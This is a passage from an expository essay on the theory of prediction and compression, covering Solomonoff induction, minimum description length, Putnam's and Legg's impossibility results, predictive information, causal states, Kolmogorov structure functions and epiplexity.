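Low regret is compatible with bad forecasts if every rival is bad too. But if the data come from a computable source, so that μ now stands for the true probabilities, the forecasts approach them. Solomonoff's theorem of 1978 bounds the total error:

Σ E[(M(0|x) − μ(0|x))² + (M(1|x) − μ(1|x))²] ≤ K ln 2,

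again apart from a constant. Here x is the record before each step, the sum runs over all steps for ever, and E is the average over the records that the source might produce. Poland and Hutter (2005), in *Asymptotics of Discrete MDL for Online Prediction*, point out that the proof is simple once one has the right inequality. At each step, the squared error is no larger than the KL divergence between the true probabilities and the forecast. Over all steps, these divergences add up to the mixture's expected regret against the source itself, and domination keeps that regret below K bits, or K ln 2 in natural logarithms.

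For a source that takes 100 bits to describe, the total squared error is at most about 69, so on average the forecasts are wrong by more than 0.1 on fewer than 7,000 steps out of infinitely many. We can't tell from the theorem when those steps come.

*On Prediction by Data Compression* (Vitányi and Li, 1997) uses a source that alternates the digits of π with random digits to illustrate what the mixture can learn. The mixture is not given the sequence's structure or the definition of π, but its forecasts approach a probability of 1/10 for every digit in the random positions and certainty about the next digit of π in the others.

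### A coin of unknown bias

To show that the best single hypothesis need not give the best prediction, Vitányi and Li imagine a coin that comes up heads either one time in three or two times in three. From what we know, the first bias has probability 2/3 and the second has probability 1/3. The likeliest hypothesis is therefore that the bias is 1/3, and it predicts heads with probability 1/3. But the best prediction takes both hypotheses into account:

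2/3 × 1/3 + 1/3 × 2/3 = 4/9.

If our probability of heads is 4/9, forecasting 4/9 has an expected log loss of 0.99 bits on the next toss, while forecasting 1/3 has 1.03. Ignoring the evidence and forecasting 50% would lose exactly 1 bit, so relying on the most likely hypothesis is worse here than ignoring the evidence. It can also lead someone to decline a favourable bet. If a bet on heads costs £1 and returns £2.50 when it wins, its expected return is £1.11, but someone who believes only the most likely hypothesis expects 83p and declines.

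Relying on a single hypothesis does less harm as evidence accumulates. If ten tosses give three heads, the odds in favour of the lower bias rise from 2 to 1 to 32 to 1. The mixture then gives heads a probability of 0.343, close to the single hypothesis's 0.333. So the choice between one hypothesis and a mixture matters most when data are scarce or many hypotheses still fit.

In this example, the mixture both predicts and compresses better than the single likeliest hypothesis. To record that the first toss was heads, a code that first names the likeliest hypothesis and then gives the toss needs 0.58 + 1.58 = 2.17 bits, rounding aside. A code based on the mixture needs −log₂(4/9), or 1.17 bits. The example refutes the idea that compressing well means finding the one best hypothesis and discarding the others.

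### "Almost always" the best strategy

Vitányi and Li nevertheless defend prediction by shortest programs. Let Km(x) be the length of the shortest program whose output starts with x. They prove that as the record x grows, the extra length Km(xy) − Km(x) needed for a continuation y of fixed length stays within a constant of −log₂ μ(y|x), the ideal code length for y once x is known. They conclude that the most likely continuation is the one that lengthens the shortest program least.

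The theorem requires that some program can calculate the source's probabilities and that the record is random relative to the source, which means roughly that it passes every computable test of whether it is typical of that source. Records that are random in this sense have a total probability of 1, which is why Vitányi and Li call compression "almost always" the best strategy. For other records, they warn that relying on the shortest programs "may result in very incorrect predictions".

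Hutter (2005), in *Sequential Predictions based on Algorithmic Complexity*, accepts the theorem but rejects the conclusion, which Vitányi and Li repeated in a 2000 paper and in their textbook. He objects that the constant can be too large to ignore. If y is a single symbol, its ideal code length may be about one bit, and an error of three bits in that length changes the probability by a factor of eight. More data don't shrink the constant. Vitányi and Li advise making y long enough to outweigh it, but that helps only if the rival continuations differ in probability by more than the error the constant allows. Hutter seems to be right that knowing every code length to within a few bits isn't enough to tell which symbol is likelier to come next.

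### Where the shortest program converges and where it fails

Hutter (2003), in *Sequence Prediction based on Monotone Complexity*, analysed a rule that predicts by comparing Km for the possible next symbols, where each extra bit halves a symbol's weight. If the source is deterministic, meaning that a program generates the whole sequence without any chance, the rule's predictions converge on the right answer. Suppose the sequence has a program of 500 bits. The shortest program for the record can then never exceed 500 bits, and each time it grows, it grows by at least one bit. The correct next symbol can therefore lengthen it at most 500 times.

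Unfortunately the wrong symbol may not lengthen it either. In his 2005 paper, Hutter builds a universal machine on which this goes on for an absurdly long time. A three-bit version of the machine works as follows:

- The program 000 prints zeros for ever.
- Each of the six programs from 001 to 110 prints a different number of zeros, from none to five, and then ones for ever.
- The bits 111 hand control to an ordinary universal machine, which runs whatever comes after them.

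Suppose the record is 000. The shortest program that continues it with 0 and the shortest that continues it with 1 both have three bits, so the shortest-program rule produces a tie. But three of the three-bit programs that fit the record continue it with 0, and only one continues it with 1. A mixture of all the programs that fit gives 1 a probability of about 1/4.

Hutter's actual example uses 64 bits where this one uses three. On an all-zero sequence, the tie then lasts for 2^64 − 2 steps, and he counts each of them as an error. Over the same steps, the probabilities the mixture gives to the wrong symbol add up to only about 44. The machine is hard to dismiss as a trick, because any program for the ordinary machine runs on it with 64 extra bits at the front, and theorists usually treat a difference of that size as harmless.

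When the source involves chance, the shortest-program rule can fail for ever, because lengths are whole numbers and so the rule has to round its forecasts, just as ordinary compressors do. If the source produces 1 with probability 5/12, the nearest available forecasts are 1/3 and 1/2, and both are off by 1/12 at every step.

Hutter shows that the rule's wrong probabilities can lead to wrong decisions. Suppose that the source produces 1 two times in five, and that somebody must choose among three actions before each symbol. The first action brings a loss of 1, but only if the symbol is 1. The second always brings a loss of 3/8. The third brings a loss of 2/3, but only if the symbol is 0. The second action is best, since the others each lose 2/5 on average. But the first action looks best if the forecast probability of the symbol 1 is 1/3 or less, and the third looks best if it is 1/2 or more.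 The rule never gives a forecast between those values, so somebody who relies on it never chooses the second action, and their average loss stays about 7% higher than necessary however long the sequence runs. This holds for every reference machine. On a machine designed for the purpose, Hutter gets a worse result with a fair coin, an average loss of 1/2 where 1/3 is possible.

Programs that print the record and then halt are no use for prediction. Adding a short fixed instruction to flip the last symbol turns a program that prints x followed by 0 into one that prints x followed by 1. The shortest programs for the two continuations therefore differ in length by at most a constant, so comparing their lengths doesn't help predict the next symbol. This applies to "print 01 fifty times", as suspected.

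These failures are surprising because the shortest program compresses nearly as well as the whole mixture. Its length exceeds −log₂ M(x) by at most twice the logarithm of the program's length, plus a constant. For a program of a million bits, the logarithmic term is about 40 bits. But a forecast depends on the difference between the code lengths of two continuations. That difference may be a fraction of a bit, so an excess of 40 bits can hide it. Hutter doesn't suggest that the shortest program fails on sequences that occur in practice. Modest extra assumptions about the source may be enough to prevent the failures.

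### Choosing one probabilistic hypothesis

A program that has to reproduce noisy data exactly must contain the noise as literal bits. The usual form of MDL avoids this by choosing a hypothesis that gives probabilities. Poland and Hutter studied how well this form of MDL predicts. They assume a finite or infinite list of hypotheses that includes the true source. Each hypothesis has a weight w and takes log₂(1/w) bits to state.

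With or without noise, the forecasts of the chosen hypothesis then converge to the true probabilities with probability 1. But its errors along the way can be larger than the mixture's. The mixture's total squared error is at most ln(1/w), where w is the weight of the true source. For MDL, Poland and Hutter prove a bound of 1/w + ln(1/w) when the best hypothesis is selected anew for each possible next symbol. For the usual practice of fitting a single hypothesis to the record and predicting with it, their bound is 21/w. If the true source takes 20 bits to state, the mixture's bound is about 14 and the smaller MDL bound is about a million.

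This upper bound is tight up to a constant factor. Poland and Hutter give an example with about a million equally weighted hypotheses. One predicts ones forever, and each of the others predicts a different number of ones and then zeros forever. If the sequence is all ones, then at every step until the list runs out, one hypothesis predicts that the zeros start at that step, and it has the same weight as the true hypothesis. An MDL rule that compares the best hypothesis for each possible next symbol therefore gives one and zero a probability of 50% each for about a million steps, and its total squared error is about half a million.

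The same growth appears with ordinary coins. Suppose the coin is fair and the rival hypotheses give heads a probability of 3/4, 5/8, 9/16 and so on, each halving the distance to 1/2. With 10,000 rivals of equal weight, the total error of MDL is at least 119, while the mixture's is at most 9.2. Poland and Hutter still call this tolerable in practice, because the error at step n shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n, but they regard a forecast stuck at 50% for a million steps as a serious problem. For independent draws such as coin tosses, other researchers have proved that MDL's errors fall quickly if the weights of the hypotheses decline fast enough. In 2005 it was an open question whether a similar result holds more generally.

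The comparison matters for building AI systems because, as Poland and Hutter observe, many common prediction methods amount to choosing one hypothesis by MDL, at least approximately. For example, an engineer trains a neural network, with some penalty to discourage fitting noise, and then uses only that network. A single model takes far less computation than a mixture, and with plenty of data it may predict nearly as well. But the proofs give no reason to think that it predicts well *because* it is the shortest description. In the mixture, too, the guarantees come from domination, which requires only that every hypothesis start with some positive weight. Sterkenburg concludes that it isn't clear what simplicity adds to the explanation, a doubt that matters for any rule that favors short hypotheses.

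### Putnam's diagonal argument

No program can compute Solomonoff's mixture, and an argument published by the philosopher Hilary Putnam in 1963 rules out any computable substitute with the same reach. Putnam was criticizing Carnap's inductive logic, which he took to be a search for a universal formal method of induction. He required such a method to be computable and to eventually detect every computable pattern, and he proved that no method can meet both requirements.

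A forecaster who only counts gives 1 a probability of (k + 1)/(n + 2) after n symbols, of which k were ones. An opponent can defeat her by always writing the symbol she thinks less likely, or 0 if she thinks both are equally likely. Her probability for 1 starts at 1/2, so the opponent writes 0. It falls to 1/3, so the opponent writes 1. It returns to 1/2, so the opponent writes 0, and then falls to 2/5, so the opponent writes 1. The resulting sequence, 010101…, is easy to predict, yet she loses at least one bit on every symbol.

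Sterkenburg's version of the proof applies to every computable predictor. Given any such predictor, we can build a sequence by computing its forecast at each step and choosing a symbol to which it gives a probability of at most 1/2. The sequence is computable because the predictor is, but the predictor never converges on it. Another computable predictor, which generates this same sequence, has no loss, so the first predictor's regret relative to it grows without limit.

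The mixture of all computable predictors avoids this problem only because it isn't computable. Computing it would require a list of exactly the programs that define proper probabilities. No program can produce that list, because no method can tell in general which programs will stop producing output.

### What semi-computability gains and loses

Leonid Levin, a student of Kolmogorov, made Solomonoff's approach rigorous by including programs that get stuck. If a program prints x and nothing more, it adds to the probability of x but not to that of x0 or x1. The probabilities of x0 and x1 can therefore add up to less than the probability of x. Theorists call such an assignment a semi-measure. It is semi-computable if a program can approximate each of its values from below. The program's estimates rise towards the true value, but we can't tell from them how far below it they are.

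A program can list all semi-computable semi-measures, and a mixture of them is itself a semi-computable semi-measure. The class therefore contains a member that dominates every other member, which Putnam's argument rules out for computable predictors.

Sterkenburg finds the gain smaller than it looks. A forecast is a ratio, M(x1)/M(x), and its estimate can go up or down even as the estimates of both numbers rise. He proves that the forecasts aren't even semi-computable. Suppose they were. Then we could examine longer and longer runs of ones until the estimated probability of another 1 rose above 1/2. This must happen eventually, because a sequence of ones is computable and the mixture learns it. We then write a 0 and begin again. The resulting sequence is also computable, so the mixture should learn it too, but this contradicts the fact that it repeatedly gives a 1 a probability above 1/2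 just before a 0.

The estimates of a forecast converge, but nobody can know when they are close to the limit or whether the next estimate will be better than the last. Anyone who wants to use a forecast must therefore decide when to stop computing. If a program makes that decision, the procedure is computable, and Putnam's argument against computable methods applies to it. If no program could make the decision, we couldn't either, on the usual assumption that a program can follow any method we can.

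Sterkenburg argues that if we give up computability and keep only the guarantee of learning every computable source, the plain mixture of computable sources is preferable to the Solomonoff–Levin definition, because its probabilities add up to 1 and its assumption about the world is more natural. He sees the Solomonoff–Levin definition more as a failure to meet either of Putnam's two demands properly than as a good compromise between them. He concludes that there can be no universal method of prediction.

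### Legg's theorem

No computable predictor can learn everything, and *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (Legg, 2006) proves that no short, elegant program can learn even every reasonably simple sequence. Legg counts a sequence as learned if the predictor makes only finitely many mistakes on it. The result holds even if the predictor has unlimited time, memory and data.

Simple predictors can learn some very complex sequences. The rule "always predict 0" learns any sequence that is all zeros after some point, even if a billion random bits come first. But every predictor fails on some sequence that is at most slightly more complex than the predictor itself. As in Putnam's argument, a program can generate such a sequence by running the predictor and outputting the opposite of each prediction, and this program is only slightly longer than the predictor. A predictor that learns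 *all* sequences of complexity up to n must therefore have a complexity of at least about n.

Legg shows that a predictor of little more than n bits is enough. The predictor has a number h built into it, which is how many programs of up to n bits never stop producing output. Writing h down takes about n bits, and h is enough to determine which programs will get stuck. The predictor runs all the programs of up to n bits in parallel until h of them have produced enough symbols, then follows one whose output matches the symbols seen so far.

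Another theorem applies Gödel's incompleteness to predictors. For any consistent formal system of mathematics that can express the question, there is a complexity n beyond which the system cannot prove that any particular program is such a predictor. If it could, a short program could search all proofs for the predictor and print it, so the predictor would have a short description after all. Legg estimates that for reasonable choices the limit is around n = 1,000. He infers that work on very general predictors must at some point become mainly experimental. The same limits apply to agents that learn from rewards, since they have to predict the rewards.

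Legg also proves that one fixed, short predictor learns every sequence whose nth symbol, from some point on, takes fewer than 2^n steps to compute. Only sequences that take longer to compute can require complex predictors, and it is hard to see why we would meet any. The theorem therefore doesn't show that weather or language requires a complex predictor. But the short predictor is impractical, because to predict the 101st symbol it runs every program of up to 100 bits for 2^101 steps each.

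### An ideal that nobody can compute

Defenders of Solomonoff induction know that it is uncomputable. Solomonoff suggested in 1997 that it could serve as "a kind of 'gold standard' for induction systems". If one caps the length of the programs and the number of steps they may run, the forecasts approach those of the full mixture as the caps rise. On this view, progress in machine learning might be progress towards the ideal, and researchers might do well to aim for it. Philosophers similarly defend ideal norms of rationality that no actual person can satisfy.

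Sterkenburg replies that this has no content as a description of machine learning, because it would fit any computable predictor researchers built. For any such predictor, one can choose a universal machine and a set of caps under which it counts as an approximation to the ideal. A method that always predicts 0 would qualify.

Sterkenburg thinks the theory is too weak to be useful as advice. There are infinitely many versions of the mixture, one for each reference machine, and the theory gives no reason to prefer any of them. Nor does it give a way to judge which approximations are better in the short run. Every approximation that we can run is computable, so it can't learn every computable source, which was the ideal's attraction. The remaining advice is roughly to consider as many hypotheses as possible. Sterkenburg would rather researchers accept that every learning method is biased towards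 some patterns, and ask which bias suits their data.

His objection to the description seems decisive unless one has a reason to prefer a particular reference machine. His objection to the advice doesn't defeat all of it, because the regret bound doesn't depend on universality. The bound holds for any pool of predictors, including one that a person can write down. A mixture of 1,000 equally weighted weather models is computable, and its total log loss never exceeds that of the best model by more than ten bits, whether the models are long or short.

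## Which bits of the past bear on the future

A lossless code has to reproduce the whole record, including everything that happened by chance. Someone who only wants to predict needs just the part that bears on the future, which is often tiny. Theorists have several ways of working out what to keep, some for sources with known probabilities and some for single strings.

### Predictive information

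The predictive information in a record is the number of bits it carries about what comes later. Bialek, Nemenman and Tishby, in *Predictability, complexity and learning*, compute it from entropies. If S(N) is the entropy of N successive symbols, then N past symbols and M future ones share

S(N) + S(M) − S(N + M)

bits. This is what an ideal code saves by compressing the past and the future together instead of separately, the same saving that Sutskever imagined for his files X and Y.

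For a fair coin, the entropy of N flips is S(N) = N bits, so the saving is N + M − (N + M), which is zero. Any part of the entropy that grows in proportion to the length of the record cancels in the same way, so only a part that grows more slowly can contribute to the saving. If a source has unchanging statistics and steady noise, the share of the record that bears on the future therefore shrinks towards zero as the record gets longer. *Complexity Through Nonextensivity* applies this to Kolmogorov complexity: most of the program needed to encode a long record describes things that are useless for predicting or acting.

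Suppose we toss a coin 1,000 times without knowing its bias, and every bias is equally likely beforehand. Storing the tosses takes 726 bits on average. Their order doesn't matter for predicting later tosses, so we can keep only the number of heads, which has 1,001 equally likely values and takes about 10 bits. Even the number of heads is partly noise. A coin that lands heads 60% of the time typically gives between about 585 and 615 heads, so counting 601 instead of 600 hardly changes our prediction. Only 4.4 of the 10 bits bear on later tosses.

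Bialek and his co-authors show that, for a source with K unknown parameters, the predictive information grows as (K/2) log₂ N, plus a constant that depends on the case. The coin has one parameter, and half of log₂ 1000 is about 5 bits, so the constant here is about −0.6 bits. Another 1,000 tosses add 722 bits to the stored record but only half a bit of predictive information.

The same quantity measures how many extra bits someone needs while learning the coin's bias, compared with someone who already knows it. The excess per toss shrinks as she learns, and by toss 1,001 it is about 0.0007 bits. Over the first 1,000 tosses it adds up to 4.4 bits, which is also the average regret of a mixture of all possible biases against the true one.

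Bialek and colleagues simulated three chains of a billion magnetic spins, each pointing up or down, to show how much sources can differ. In the first chain, only neighbouring spins influence each other, and the strength of the influence is fixed. In the second, the strength changes at random every 400,000 spins. In the third, distant spins also influence each other, and all the strengths change. The entropy of short stretches grows almost linearly with their length in all three chains, and the linear part doesn't distinguish them. After subtracting it, the researchers found that the remainder is constant for the first chain, grows logarithmically for the second, where there is one strength to learn, and grows as a power of the length for the third, where there are many. They mention hints that language behaves like the third chain. If so, the predictive information in a text grows much faster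 with length than it does in a series of coin tosses, though still more slowly than the number of bits needed to store the text.

### The smallest memory that predicts as well

Predictive information is an amount, so it doesn't specify what a predictor should remember. James Crutchfield and Karl Young proposed an answer in 1989, and *Computational Mechanics* (Shalizi and Crutchfield, 1999) backed it with proofs. Two pasts belong to the same group if they give the same probabilities for every possible future. These groups are called causal states, and a predictor only needs to remember which one the past belongs to.

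The golden mean process is a simple example. *Regularities Unseen, Randomness Observed* defines it as producing 0 and 1 with equal probability, except that after a 0 the next symbol is always 1. Only the last symbol matters for predicting the future, so there are two causal states. After a 1, the next symbol takes one bit to record, and after a 0 it takes none. Two thirds of the symbols are 1s, so storage takes an average of 0.67 bits per symbol. Remembering the current state takes 0.92 bits, the entropy of a choice with probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3, although the past and the future share only 0.25 bits.

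A predictor has to remember 0.92 bits in order to use 0.25, because it can't tell beforehand whether the state will make a difference. The unused part is what remains uncertain when the last symbol is guessed from the ones that came after it. If the next symbol is 0, the last one must have been 1. If the next symbol is 1, which happens two times in three, the last one is equally likely to have been 0 or 1, and symbols further on don't help. On average, 0.67 bits of the state therefore can't be recovered from later symbols. *Synchronization and Control in Intrinsic and Designed Computation* (2010) calls this gap between 0.92 and 0.25 the crypticity of the process.

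Some processes have no such gap. *Information Accessibility and Cryptic Processes* (2009) compares the golden mean process with the Even process, in which 1s come in unbroken runs of even length. Both take the same space per symbol to store and need the same amount of memory, but in the Even process all of that memory shows up in the future symbols. The table adds three other sources.

| Source | Bits to store 1,000 symbols | Bits of memory | Bits shared with the future |
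|---|---|---|---|
| 0101… with a random first symbol | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Fair coin | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Golden mean process | 667 | 0.92 | 0.25 |
| Even process | 668 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Coin of unknown bias | 726 | 10 | 4.4 |

A record of fair coin flips takes the most storage even after lossless compression, but a predictor doesn't need to remember any of the flips. So how far a lossless code can shrink a record is evidently a poor guide to how much of the record a predictor needs.

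Shalizi and Crutchfield prove that causal states predict futures of every length as well as the whole past does, and that no other grouping that predicts as well needs less memory. A group that combined pasts with different prospects would have to average their forecasts, which would predict worse than a separate forecast for each. Any other grouping that predicts as well as the causal states can therefore only split them further, which never reduces the memory required. Shalizi and Crutchfield also prove that the smallest grouping is unique, apart from differences that have probability zero.

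These theorems assume that the statistics of the process never change and that we already know all the probabilities. They also concern what Shalizi and Crutchfield call the hardest job, predicting futures of all lengths. Someone who needs to predict only the next ten symbols may be able to merge some of the states.

According to *An Algorithm for Pattern Discovery in Time Series*, states that predict as well as the whole past are enough to carry out the best prediction strategy under any reasonable loss function. This supports the thesis that compression helps with almost any goal, since one compressed summary of the past can serve predictors with very different aims. But a particular aim may require remembering much less. Suppose a gambler earns a point for every symbol of the golden mean process she guesses correctly. After a 0 she should guess 1, and after a 1 both guesses are equally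 good, so she can guess 1 every time and needs no memory. If she may also choose her stakes, she should remember the last symbol, because a bet on 1 after a 0 can't lose.

Sometimes even the causal states take more memory than a predictor has. The information bottleneck, a method that Tishby developed with Fernando Pereira and Bialek, deals with this by putting a price on memory. It looks for the summary of the past that minimises

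(bits kept about the past) − β × (bits kept about the future),

where β is how many bits of memory one bit of prediction is worth. Suppose the past contains two unrelated facts of one bit each, one carrying half a bit about the future and the other a hundredth of a bit. With β = 10, the more useful fact is worth five bits and costs one, so it is worth remembering. The other is worth a tenth of a bit and also costs one, so it isn't. If β is very large, the method keeps everything that matters to any forecast, as the causal states do. The word "future" in the formula can also stand for whatever else one wants to know. That allows a goal to decide which bits count, at the price of a summary that may be useless for other goals.

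### Pattern and noise in a single string

Kolmogorov wanted to do without probabilities here too. In the 1970s he proposed splitting the description of a single string into two parts. One part describes a set that contains the string, and the other picks the string out of that set. Vereshchagin and Vitányi, in *Kolmogorov's Structure Functions and Model Selection*, give the example of a series of astronomical observations, where the law of gravity is the meaningful part of the description and the particular parameters of the observations are the accidental part.

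A string of 1,000 bits that contains 200 ones and has no other pattern can be described in two parts, first a set that contains the string and then which member of the set it is. If the set is "all strings of 1,000 bits", describing it takes very little, but picking out the string takes 1,000 bits. If the set is "all strings of 1,000 bits with exactly 200 ones", its description needs about 10 more bits to state the number 200, but picking out the string takes only 717 bits, so the total is about 727. A set containing only this string also gives a total of about 727 bits, but its description includes all the noise.

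Kolmogorov's structure function describes this trade-off. For each number k, it takes the smallest set that contains the string and that a program of at most k bits can describe, and gives the number of bits needed to pick the string out of that set. In the example, it starts near 1,000 and drops to 717 when k reaches about 10, the point at which the program has described the pattern. After that, it falls by only one bit for each bit added to k, because the extra bits describe noise.

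Vereshchagin and Vitányi prove that the shortest two-part description selects a model that fits the data about as well as any model of the allowed complexity can. This holds for every string, even if the true source is not among the models. The selected model need not be the true source, and sometimes it shouldn't be. If 100,000 tosses of a fair coin happened to come up all tails, "a fair coin" would be the true source but a bad account of the data.

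The sophistication of a string is the length of the shortest program for a set of which the string is a typical member. The string with 200 ones has a sophistication of about 10 bits, plus a small constant. A million coin tosses and a million zeros both have almost none, although their Kolmogorov complexities differ about as much as possible. Sophistication therefore comes much closer than complexity to measuring what there is to learn from a string.

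Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) explain in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that highly sophisticated strings exist, but by a theorem of Chaitin's, each formal system has a limit above which it cannot prove any particular string's sophistication to be. That limit is often no more than a few thousand bits, while the largest AI models store terabytes. Epstein (2024) adds in *On Kolmogorov Structure Functions* that structure functions are flat for all strings that carry little information about which programs halt. He takes these to include every string in the physical world, and concludes that two-part codes are useful only with a restricted class of models.

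### When computing is limited

The problem with sophistication is that it allows unlimited computing. The rules of chess fit into a short program, and a slightly longer one could print the best move in every position, given enough time. A complete guide to perfect chess would therefore contain hardly more information than the rules, if judged by program length alone.

Charles Bennett's logical depth is the time, in steps, that the shortest program for an object takes to produce it. A million zeros are shallow because their shortest program prints them quickly. A million coin tosses are also shallow, since their shortest program more or less contains them. The chess guide would presumably be very deep. But depth counts steps, so it doesn't measure how many bits a predictor should learn from the object.

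Finzi and colleagues propose a measure in bits, which they call epiplexity. Suppose an observer can run programs for at most T steps. Among all programs P that assign probabilities to the data X within that limit, choose the one that minimises

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)],

where |P| is the length of the program and the second term is its expected log loss on the data. The length of the chosen program is the epiplexity of the data, and its expected log loss is the time-bounded entropy. This is an MDL code with a deadline, and the deadline changes what counts as noise. If a pseudorandom generator stretches a seed of 1,000 bits to 2,000, the output has an entropy of 1,000 bits. For an observer who can't break the generator, Finzi and his co-authors prove that the time-bounded entropy is close to 2,000 bits and that the epiplexity is close to zero. There is plenty of apparent noise and almost nothing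 to learn.

They tested the idea on cellular automata, rows of cells that are each either 0 or 1. At every step, a fixed rule sets each cell according to its own value and those of its two neighbours. There are only 256 such rules, so eight bits are enough to name one. The researchers started with random rows of 64 cells, ran a rule for 48 steps, and trained language models to predict the final row from the initial one. With unlimited computing, all three of the rules they compared would be trivial, because the initial row determines the final one. The models' results were very different:

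- Under rule 15 the patterns are periodic, and the models soon predicted them perfectly. Entropy and epiplexity were both low.
- Under rule 30 the models made no progress at all. Time-bounded entropy was as high as it can be, and there was no epiplexity.
- Under rule 54 the loss kept falling slowly as training continued. The models were still finding structure, and epiplexity was high.

Finzi and his co-authors estimate epiplexity in two ways. The simpler is to plot the model's loss during training and take the area between the curve and its final level. Bialek and colleagues obtain predictive information in much the same way for an ideal learner, as the total excess code length during learning. A real network may stop improving well above the ideal loss, and the simpler estimate then counts everything the network failed to learn as noise. Finzi's team acknowledges that this estimate isn't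 rigorous. Their more rigorous method is two to ten times slower and usually gives values several times smaller, though the two methods tend to rank datasets similarly.

In another experiment, they trained models on chess games with the moves placed either before or after the final position. When the position comes last, the model can work it out by following the moves. When it comes first, the model has to infer how the game might have led there. With enough training, this harder order gave higher time-bounded entropy, meaning the models compressed the same games less well, but also higher epiplexity, meaning they absorbed more structure. This doesn't fit the idea that better compression always means more learning.

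Finzi and colleagues have only proved that data exists whose epiplexity grows with the logarithm of its length, which is far less than they measure in natural data. They also stress that the structure a model learns may be irrelevant to a particular task. Epiplexity describes how much structure is available but not the resources needed to learn it, for which *A Thermodynamic Theory of Learning I* (2026) offers a complementary theory. According to *Compositional Objectives* (2026), existing estimates of epiplexity don't naturally give the easily computed signal needed to train on it directly.

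The definition still measures compression more than prediction, because it requires a program to compute the probability of a complete message quickly, but not the probability of the next symbol. For the earlier source that emits g(x) and then the seed x, a short, fast program can check whether the first part of a message matches the seed at the end and assign the right probability. By this definition, the source has a time-bounded entropy of only about n bits, although anyone predicting it symbol by symbol loses nearly 2n bits or more. The language models in the experiments predicted symbol by symbol, so the measured values don't have this problem.

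### Does prediction need lossy compression?

Critics of Solomonoff induction object that it relies on the wrong kind of compression. If an agent watches the world through a digital camera, every program in the mixture has to reproduce the past images exactly, including the random flicker of single pixels. People and animals use hypotheses that fit the past only approximately, and these often predict better than hypotheses that fit every detail. On this view, prediction benefits from lossy compression, which discards fine detail as the JPEG image format does, rather than lossless compression, which keeps every pixel as PNG does.

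Defenders reply that a good lossless code already separates pattern from noise. A program can contain a simple theory of the scene followed by a list of corrections. If the errors are random, no theory can shorten the list, and an elaborate theory meant to explain them only makes the program longer. A theory that is only close to the truth can still shorten the code, because small errors take fewer bits to write down than large ones. Suppose theory A takes 100 bits more to state than theory B, but B's errors are typically 5% larger. Each observation then takes log₂ 1.05, or 0.07, more bits to encode under B. After about 1,420 observations the total code lengths are equal, and after about 95 more the odds are 100 to 1 in favour of A.

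The reply seems right about overfitting. Fitting the past exactly does no harm as long as the code's length includes every bit used to do so, and the bounds on the mixture's errors hold for noisy sources too. But the critics are partly right, because the corrections serve only to reproduce the past. Once the agent has settled on a theory, it can delete them, leaving a lossy summary, and forecast just as well. For the string with 200 ones, it would keep 10 bits and delete 717.

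Compression doesn't automatically separate pattern from noise, either. The set that contains only the string itself gave the same total length, with pattern and noise in a single block. An arithmetic code based on a mixture has no separate block for the pattern, which is in the predictor that runs alongside the code. We need a further rule, such as "take the smallest model that reaches the shortest total", to decide which bits are worth keeping.

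JPEG is a poor model for the critics' position because it discards detail that people hardly notice when they look at the picture, and that detail may be what matters later. A warning light on a dashboard may take up only a few pixels of an image, but it is a better guide to the next hour of driving than the whole sky. Lossy compression helps a predictor only if the code discards information based on its bearing on the future.

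Anyone who discards data also risks losing something useful if their hypotheses are wrong. Suppose someone believes she is watching coin tosses and records only the number of ones. If the sequence is 0101…01, her record of 50 ones in 100 symbols suggests a fair coin, and she has lost the pattern that would have let her predict every symbol. Bialek and his co-authors write that nonpredictive information is useless to an organism, because sensory information can guide an action only if it bears on conditions at the time of the action. That holds for an organism that already knows what kind of source it faces. If it might be wrong about that, a fuller record gives it some protection against the error, and lossless compression reduces the space needed to keep one.

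If any compression is the core of prediction, then, it is the lossy kind that groups pasts that give the same probabilities for the future. A lossless code can be used to score a predictor, since its length measures the total log loss, but most of the bits it stores never affect a forecast. Grouping pasts saves memory, and it is also necessary for learning from experience. There are 2^1000 possible records of 1,000 coin tosses, so no one will ever see the same record twice. We can learn from them only by treating different records as alike, for instance because they have the same number of heads.

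A predictor can forecast equally well without the *smallest* summary. By Shalizi and Crutchfield's theorem, the whole past predicts exactly as well as the causal states, and so does any grouping of pasts finer than the causal states. A predictor that also remembers the order of the tosses loses no accuracy, as long as it ignores the order when it forecasts. The smallest summary is an advantage only when memory, computing time or energy is scarce.

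## Short description as a rule for choosing hypotheses

Even someone with plenty of memory might prefer short hypotheses because she thinks they are more likely to be right. This is a form of Occam's razor, the maxim that one should choose the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Minimum description length (MDL) turns the maxim into a calculation that gives sensible answers in easy cases. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether it does so because it favors short hypotheses.

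### What a parameter costs

Suppose 100 tosses of a coin give 80 heads. The hypothesis that the coin is fair takes almost no bits to state, and a code based on it needs 100 bits for the tosses. A code based on an 80% chance of heads needs only 72 bits for the tosses, but the description must also include the 80%. A hundred tosses typically fix the bias only to within about five percentage points either way, so stating it to the nearest tenth is precise enough. Naming one of ten values takes about 3 bits. The total is about 75 bits, which is less than 100, so the biased coin is the better hypothesis under MDL.

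If the tosses give 55 heads instead, the best-fitting bias needs 99 bits for the tosses and the same 3 for the parameter. That is more than 100, so MDL selects the fair coin. It would select the biased coin if there were at least 61 heads. It would also do so if the proportion stayed at 55% but there were more data. With 5,500 heads in 10,000 tosses, the best-fitting bias saves 72 bits on the tosses, while a suitably precise parameter takes fewer than 7.

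Without this penalty, we would always choose the more flexible hypothesis. *The Minimum Description Length Principle* (2016) gives the example of a distribution that can lean left or right. It often fits a small sample from a normal distribution better than the normal distribution does, because chance makes most small samples slightly lopsided.

MDL also has a sequential form that doesn't require stating a parameter. A forecaster predicts each toss from the earlier ones and adds up the log loss. If the forecaster gives heads a probability of (k + 1)/(n + 2) after k heads in n tosses, the total loss is 75.5 bits on a record with 80 heads and 102.3 bits on one with 55, whatever the order of the tosses. The conclusions are therefore the same as before. Instead of using bits to state the parameter, this method loses bits through poor early forecasts, while the forecaster is still learning the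 bias. Philip Dawid, a statistician, named this the prequential approach in 1984.

The sequential form seems to me easier to defend, because it measures how well a method predicted data it had not yet seen. This measure doesn't involve simplicity, and description length is only its unit.

In the two-part form, the bits for the hypothesis need a justification of their own. *Learning Logical Rules using Minimum Message Length* (2025) uses a close relative of MDL, in which the cost of a hypothesis h and examples E is

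C(h, E) = −log₂ P(h) − log₂ P(E|h).

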